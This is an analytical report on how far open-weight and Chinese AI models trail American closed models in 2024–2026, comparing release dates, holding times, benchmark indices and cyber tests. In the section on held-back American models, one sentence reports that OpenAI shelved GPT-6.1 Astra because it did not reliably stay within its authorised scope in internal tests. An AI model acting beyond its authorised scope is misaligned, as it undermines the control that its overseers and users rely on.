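A general release doesn't always have a single, clear date either. Subscribers could use Fable 5 from 9 June, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, but some customers had tested it earlier. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

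Moving only the American date back compares a private date with a public one. A fair comparison of the developers' progress has to move both:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

The holding time is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an American company holds a model for 60 days, and a Chinese company holds its own for 20 days and releases it 37 days after the American one. The Chinese company then finished its model 77 days after the American company did. If both companies hold their models for the same time, the gap between the release dates equals the gap between the finishing dates.

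A customer choosing between products cares about the public release dates. Defenders against cyberattacks can prepare from the day they get access to the closed model, which for some organisations was 7 April, until attackers can download an equally capable one.

There is also an argument for using public release dates if followers learn from the leader's outputs. A developer can't train on a model's answers until someone with access can collect them, so some of the catching up may have to wait for the release. Buck and Anders think open-weight developers probably relied heavily on this kind of training.

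### Kimi K3 from three starting dates

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. It published them late on the night of 27 July, according to 北京日报's *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026).

| Clock starts | Date | Days to K3's service | Days to K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 142 | 153 |
| Partners get Mythos Preview | 7 April | 100 | 111 |
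| Fable 5 goes on general release | 9 June | 37 | 48 |

The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after a surge in demand, so the service launch didn't make Kimi K3 available to everyone. Some users may have first got access to the model through another company's copy of the weights.

The lag should be measured from the first closed model that was at least as good as Kimi K3, so using the April date requires evidence that Mythos Preview was that good. Kimi K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, so Mythos Preview would need at least 57 on that version. That score would have put it second in the company's June ranking on version 4.1, but it was not in the top three, presumably because Artificial Analysis couldn't test it.

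R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) gives April scores of 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores must come from an older version of the index, because GPT-5.4 scored only 51 on version 4.1. They are therefore not directly comparable with Kimi K3's score, though they appear to match it.

Mythos Preview would probably have reached 57 on the index. In Anthropic's own tests, it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, against 75.1% and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. In CAISI's tests, it also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both software benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the index. The 100-day lag is therefore plausible, but it depends on a score that nobody has published. The April start date is better supported for cyber, because Mythos Preview clearly beat Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

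A February start date needs more evidence. Except where noted, the results in Anthropic's system card are for the final version of Mythos Preview, so they don't show how good the early version was.

The April date makes no difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a public model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had already passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, 133 days before the service launch. Counting from Anthropic's internal use in February would add only nine days to the lag. By that standard, OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.4 Pro should also count, and it may have started even earlier.

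The end date used also affects comparisons between studies. Raschka's estimated lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 is exactly the time from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to the publication of Kimi K3's weights, so he seems to have measured to that date. Epoch AI measures to the launch of the Kimi K3 service. If it also measured to the publication of the weights, its estimate would be 144 days, and the difference between the two estimates would grow from 38 days to 49.

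### American models held back

Mythos Preview was one of several models that American companies gave only to selected users in early 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. In September, Anthropic again released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is open only to approved users.

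OpenAI similarly planned to give only a small group of testers GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A model can therefore be public for one purpose and restricted for another. Fable 5 passes requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its filters detect questions about cyber security, biology or chemistry, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured 10.75 capability flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. An open-weight model that scored between them would be weaker than Mythos 5 but stronger than what Anthropic offers the public for this kind of work. GLM-5.3 may have been such a model. Z.ai's figures put it at about 70% of Mythos 5's ExploitBench score, while Anthropic's put Opus 4.8 at about half. The two companies' results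 may not be comparable.

Leaving out restricted models can shorten the measured open-weight and Chinese lags but cannot lengthen them. Tests run with safeguards off, such as those by AISI and CAISI, also measure the restricted abilities, but outsiders usually need the developer's help to run them.

OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If GPT-6.1 was better than the released models, the gap in points was wider than public scores showed.

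Counting a model that OpenAI withheld would lengthen the lag in months only if that model reached an open-weight model's level before any public closed model did. In that case, leaving it out could make the open-weight model appear to have no lag, although OpenAI had reached that level first.

### Chinese weights that come late or not at all

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights until 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai intended, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first.

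On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was 129 days behind Mythos Preview when Z.ai announced it and 143 days behind when the weights came out. The delay added two weeks to the open-weight lag but did not affect the Chinese lag. Kimi K3's delay likewise added 11 days to the open-weight lag only.

Some Chinese flagship models never become open-weight, so they can shorten the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an API, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index at the end of March 2026. The best Chinese score until then was 148.2, for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. A closed model therefore led the Chinese models in the data for about a week, until Z.ai released GLM-5.1.

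This did not change the Chinese lag as measured by central scores. Both models scored above xAI's Grok 4, at 147.4, and below GPT-5, at 150, so GPT-5 was the first American model ahead of either. Three weeks later, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) scored 150.2, but on the same day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. On this index, closed Chinese models therefore made little difference in the spring of 2026. Qwen4-Max could change that later in the year.

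Closed Chinese models are also harder to classify and test. Epoch AI's data has no access type for Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview), so a program that selects models by access type could miss it. Testers can't run closed models on their own servers, so they have to send even private test questions to the developer.

If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the Chinese and open-weight lags could move in opposite directions. If a closed Chinese model then matched an American model from two months earlier, the Chinese lag would fall to two months, while the open-weight lag would keep growing until someone published the weights of an equally good model. Moonshot was still publishing weights in November, when it released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls the model Moonshot's flagship.

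### How long companies hold their models

The evidence on American companies is patchy. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. They think competition now leads companies to release most models soon after training and testing. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the most advanced models are used internally for weeks or months before any public release.

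GPT-4's seven months and Mythos Preview's six weeks cover different stages, so comparing them doesn't show whether companies hold models for less time than they used to. The GPT-4 period runs from the end of the main training stage to public release, while the Mythos Preview period runs from first internal use to access for selected partners. Anthropic made Fable 5, its first public model of that class, generally available 105 days after it first used Mythos Preview internally.

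The best outside evidence comes from the research group METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. None of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings.

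If the summary is right, public documentation had caught up with the companies' internal models within about three months. That counts against some outsiders' assumption that internal models are usually six months ahead. But documented models haven't necessarily been released, and Mythos Preview was among those documented by May.

METR's exercise included no Chinese companies, and there seems to be no comparable evidence about them. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously under the name Ox Alpha before releasing it, according to The Geek's *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*, so people outside the company were using at least one Chinese model before its official launch. The gaps of 11 and 14 days before Moonshot and Z.ai published their weights don't show how long either company had been using its model internally.

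The White House's unproven accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs gives a rough limit on how long Moonshot held the finished model before launch. Moonshot had not publicly responded when the weights came out, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If the accusation is true, and Moonshot collected the outputs after Fable 5's general release, it would have finished Kimi K3 less than 37 days before launch. If Anthropic also held Fable 5 for six weeks before that release, as it held Mythos Preview before giving it to partners, Moonshot would have finished its model 42 to 79 days after Anthropic did.

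## Whether the lag narrowed or widened in 2025 and 2026

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones in early 2024, about four months behind in early 2025 and almost seven months behind in early 2026. Kimi K3 then shortened the lag in July 2026. The lag narrowed from 2025 to 2026 on several other measures, and much of the disagreement between measures depends on how a few models score on each.

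### From GPT-4 to R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI put open-weight models about a year behind and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had matched GPT-4 after about 16 months. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, Llama 3.1 405B is also the first open-weight model above GPT-4, with 129.0 points to GPT-4's 126.2.

The wait was long partly because closed models had hardly improved. Their record rose only from 126.2 to 130.0 in those 16 months. On 22 July 2024, the day before Llama 3.1 405B came out, the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was 16 months behind but only 4.7 points below the record. Llama 3.1 405B cut the lag to 33 days, counted from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

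OpenAI's first reasoning models then raised the record to 142.7 by 17 December. Epoch AI compared the strongest of them, o1, with Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. Phi-4 was 20 percentage points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 29 behind on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test. On the index it was 11.6 points behind, more than twice July's gap. Yet in time it was only 3.2 months behind, because the first closed models to beat it had come out in September.

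DeepSeek's R1 closed most of this gap on 20 January 2025. It scored higher on the index than o1-preview, which was 130 days old, and came within three points of o1, which was 34 days old.

### One rule for the whole period

Epoch AI's published estimates of three and four months can't show a trend because they cover different periods and use different methods. The first covers 34 months, including the long wait to match GPT-4 and the arrival of R1, while the second covers five months.

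The table below uses the September scores to measure the lag the same way throughout. The lag on any given day is the number of days since the release of the first closed model that scored higher than the best open-weight model available that day. Each figure is the average of these daily lags over a period. The Chinese column compares the best Chinese model, open or closed, with American models in the same way.

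| Period | Open-weight lag in months | Chinese lag in months | Open-weight gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| July–December 2024 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| January–June 2025 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| July–August 2026 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

The open-weight lag was shortest in the first half of 2025 and grew by about three months over the following year. Most of that growth came in the second half of 2025, when open-weight developers released several better models, but none surpassed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April. The gap in points hardly changed in 2025, then widened sharply in early 2026.

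The Chinese lag fell later than the open-weight lag because Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, shortened only the open-weight lag. From 2025 on, the two columns are almost the same. A closed Chinese model made a difference only from 19 May to 15 July 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max led every open-weight model and shortened the Chinese lag by 23 days.

These figures ignore the margins of error in the scores. For January to May 2026, the rule gives an open-weight lag of 6.7 months, while Epoch AI's strict version gives six. The lags in the table may therefore be slightly too high, but that matters less when comparing periods.

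### How the lag can shrink while the gap grows

A follower 12 months behind a frontier that gains six points a year is six points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year and the lag falls to seven months, the gap still grows to about eight points (7/12 × 14 = 8.2). The lag would have to fall to 5.1 months to keep the gap at six points.

By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier advanced 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after them. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, the average open-weight lag fell from 12.6 months to 6.7, while the average gap in points rose from 6.7 to 9.5.

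This can happen because the lag and the gap depend on the closed models' pace at different times. The gap depends on how fast closed models are improving now. The lag depends on how fast they were improving when they passed the level that open-weight models have just reached. If both sides improve smoothly:

change in lag, in months per month = 1 − (open-weight pace now / closed pace at that earlier time)

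change in gap, in points per year = closed pace now − open-weight pace now

Suppose open-weight models gain ten points a year and are passing levels that closed models climbed through at six points a year. The lag then shrinks by two-thirds of a month every month. If closed models now gain 14 points a year, the gap in scores still grows by four points a year.

The lag can't keep shrinking this way for long. Once open-weight models reach the levels that closed models passed at 14 points a year, the lag grows by about 3.4 months a year if open-weight models still gain ten points a year. Open-weight models reached those levels in January 2025 with R1. Since then, the lag and the gap should have tended to move in the same direction, apart from the jumps that each release causes.

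The scores since R1 fit this quite well. A straight line through the 11 open-weight models that set records from R1 to Kimi K3 rises by 10.4 points a year. A line through the 12 closed record holders from o1 to Claude Fable 5 rises by 13.9. At those rates, the lag should grow by three months a year. The average lags for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 differ by 2.9 months.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Lag in months | Gap in points |
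|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| 17 December 2024 | Phi-4 | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 15 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

On a single day, a long lag in months can coincide with a small gap in points. In July 2024 the lag was five times as long as in December, but the gap was less than half as wide. The lag is the more useful measure for a defender who wants to know how much time is left, while a customer choosing a model for a difficult job has more reason to care about the gap.

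### What the other measures show

The next table compares each measure only with its own earlier results.

| Measure | Earlier lag in months | Later lag in months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, same rule throughout | 3.8 (early 2025) | 6.7 (early 2026), 5.7 (July–August 2026) | Wider, then narrower |
| 17 public and private benchmarks | Shortest around January 2025 | 4–6 public, 8–10 private (May 2026) | Wider |
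| Artificial Analysis's index, on release day | 9.8 (December 2024) | 2.2 (April 2026), 3.4 (June), 1.2 (July) | Narrower |
| Raschka's figures, on release day | 4.3 (January 2025) | 3.1 (July 2026), 2.1 (November) | Narrower |
| CAISI, overall | 8 (April 2026) | 6 (June 2026) | Narrower, with changed tests |
| CAISI, cyber | About 4 (June 2026) | About 4 (August 2026) | No change |
| UK AISI, cyber | 6–10 (January–September 2025) | 4–7 (April–June 2026) | Narrower |

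The study of 17 benchmarks agrees best with the index. The lag it measures has grown since R1 on both public and private tests. The two groups share no benchmarks, so a few odd tests are unlikely to explain the growth. Contamination doesn't explain it either, because if open-weight developers had increasingly trained on public questions, the lag on public tests should have shrunk. But most of the study's data comes from Epoch AI's database, so it is only partly independent of the index.

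In August 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also concluded that the gap was not shrinking, based on a single benchmark, WeirdML. It called the conclusion tentative and the data very limited.

The large narrowing of the lag on Artificial Analysis's index looks less convincing. It depends on the 9.8-month lag reported for DeepSeek V3 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, whose early figures are less reliable. On Epoch AI's index, V3 was only 3.4 months behind. The three figures from 2026 show no clear trend.

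Raschka's series narrows for a different reason. R1 has the longest lag of the three launches in the table, but the shortest of any open-weight record holder since 2025 on Epoch AI's index. On Raschka's index, OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached R1's level, so the lag is 130 days. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, so the count starts with o1 and the lag is 34 days. This difference in how R1 and o1-preview score is enough to make Raschka's series narrow and Epoch AI's widen.

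### Two results from CAISI and two from AISI

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six, but this doesn't show that the best open-weight models gained ground. The first figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the second is for GLM-5.2, released 53 days later. Epoch AI's index also shows a fall between these two models, from 8.5 months behind at release to 6.9. But V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model in April. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only 5.0 months behind on Epoch's index. The lag at release therefore grew by almost two months from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2.

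CAISI's charts also have trend lines for the best American and Chinese models. CAISI hasn't published the slopes, so it is hard to tell whether the lines diverge, or how quickly. Diverging lines wouldn't prove that the lag in months was growing. If American progress speeds up from 25 rating points a month to 50 and Chinese models follow the same path eight months later, the gap will grow from 200 points to 400 while the lag stays at eight months.

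The best evidence for a narrowing lag comes from cyber tests. The same team at AISI produced both ranges, and it chose a subset of 70 short tasks to compare new models with old ones. The ranges overlap, though, and one of the two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, may belong nearer the old range. On the short tasks, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places it between Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5.0 months older, and GPT-5, which was 8.5 months older. GLM-5.2, with a lag of 4.3 months, is the clearer case of improvement.

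AISI's July figures also compare open-weight models with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 partly did so in August, when it roughly equalled Mythos Preview at building attacks, about four months after that model appeared. CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in cyber, the same as GLM-5.2. So the cyber lag probably shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stayed about the same.

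The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's cyber results fit this pattern, with Chinese open-weight models getting stronger but still well behind the leading American ones.

The cyber results and the index could both be right, because open-weight models could be catching up faster at hacking than at other tasks. But AISI has compared only two periods.

### How few models decide the trend

R1 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index for 128 of the 181 days in the first half of 2025. Without it, the average lag for those months would be 4.9 months instead of 3.8. The lag would then have stayed the same as in the previous half-year instead of falling, and its growth since would be under two months instead of almost three. This assumes that other developers would have released the same models without R1 to learn from.

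The choice of first and last model has an even larger effect. The table gives the average yearly gain, in index points, of open-weight models between two releases.

| | To GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | To Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek V3 (26 December 2024) | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| From R1 (20 January 2025) | 8.8 | 11.9 |

Closed models gained about 14 points a year. Open-weight models appear to be catching up if measured from V3 to Kimi K3, but falling behind fast if measured from R1 to GLM-5.2. The two start dates are only 25 days apart, and the two end dates are 30 days apart.

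Fitting a line through all the record holders reduces this problem. The pace since R1 is 10.4 points a year with Kimi K3 and 9.1 without it. Starting from V3 instead raises it to 11.8. All three figures are below 14, which is fairly good evidence that open-weight models lost some ground on this index between early 2025 and mid-2026, though it comes from about a dozen models.

Three months without a better open-weight model can also undo the effect of a strong release. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on 16 July. By 31 August the lag had grown to 5.9 months, although no closed model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 since June. If no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3 by mid-October, the lag would have been 7.4 months, longer than the average for the first half of the year.

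### The dispute over Kimi K3

The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had caught up. On Arena, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for text, while costing 40% less. American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Kimi K3 seemed to have erased that lead, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.

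Benchmark results gave this view some support. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many tests and ahead of all other models. Both leading models were less than six weeks old at the time.

The blogger thezvi argued that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six. He expected its benchmark scores to overstate its ability, partly because it used so many tokens. Epoch AI later scored it as 4.4 months behind. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI found it much worse at hacking than the best American models.

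Kimi K3's token use also weakens the argument based on its price. If it costs 40% less per token than Opus 4.8, using 67% more tokens for the same job would cancel the saving. thezvi compared its token use with that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Opus 4.8, so it isn't clear how much of the saving remained.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Arena voters preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of every closed model, so it had no lag on that task. thezvi was estimating general ability, including skills that Arena voters rarely test. A result on one popular coding leaderboard is weak evidence about closed models' lead in fields such as cyber security, where governments worry about it most.

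Kimi K3 cut the gap on Epoch AI's index by half and the lag by almost half. Axios was right that this was a large change overnight, but "erased" overstates it.

Comparing Kimi K3 on its first day with an older model also makes the change look larger. GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind at launch and had fallen another month behind by the time Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot's previous record holder, Kimi K2.6, was 5.0 months behind on its first day, only about half a month more than Kimi K3. By that comparison, Moonshot roughly kept pace with the American frontier while its score rose several points.

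Later Chinese models suggest that Kimi K3 was not a lucky exception. On 2 August Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4 on Epoch AI's index, just under Kimi K3's 157.3. The first American models to beat either one came out on 5 March, so from 2 August on, the Chinese lag would have been the same without Kimi K3.

The open-weight lag depends more on Kimi K3. Without it, the average for July and August would be 7.4 months instead of 5.7, even if DeepSeek's updated models from that summer are counted as open-weight. Chinese developers as a group had moved closer to the frontier by August, but only one of them had published the weights of a model at that level.

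### Readings from late 2026

DeepSeek narrowed its lag somewhat over the summer. The updated V4 Pro of 13 August scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index, six points more than the April version. Its lag on release day was 6.2 months, compared with 8.5 for the original. The evidence for its smaller successor, V4.1 Flash, is limited to mixed results on single tests.

Most newer results can't show a trend because their measures have no earlier edition to compare with. This applies to the lags that Epoch AI found in the autumn, six to seven months in cyber and about seven in furniture assembly. Epoch AI writes on its page on open-weight models that they are getting closer to the best closed ones. But its general estimates of the lag rose slightly, from three months to four, and the gap on the index was wider in the first half of 2026 than in any half-year since the start of 2024.

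In Raschka's figures, the newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on its first day in November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July, but within a month the lag had grown back to nearly 95 days. The next strong open-weight release will shorten the lag again. Comparing that model's first-day lag with the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a fair test of the trend.

Epoch AI's September scores stop before GPT-6 Astra and don't include GLM-5.3, so they don't show how the gap on its index changed in the autumn. The first scores for a new period can also be misleading. In October 2025, when newer open-weight models had too few results for an index score, the gap appeared to be 10.4 points. In the September 2026 data, the gap at the end of October 2025 is 5.3 points. Most of the change comes from open-weight models that had no score at the time, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and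 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which have almost equal scores in the newer data.
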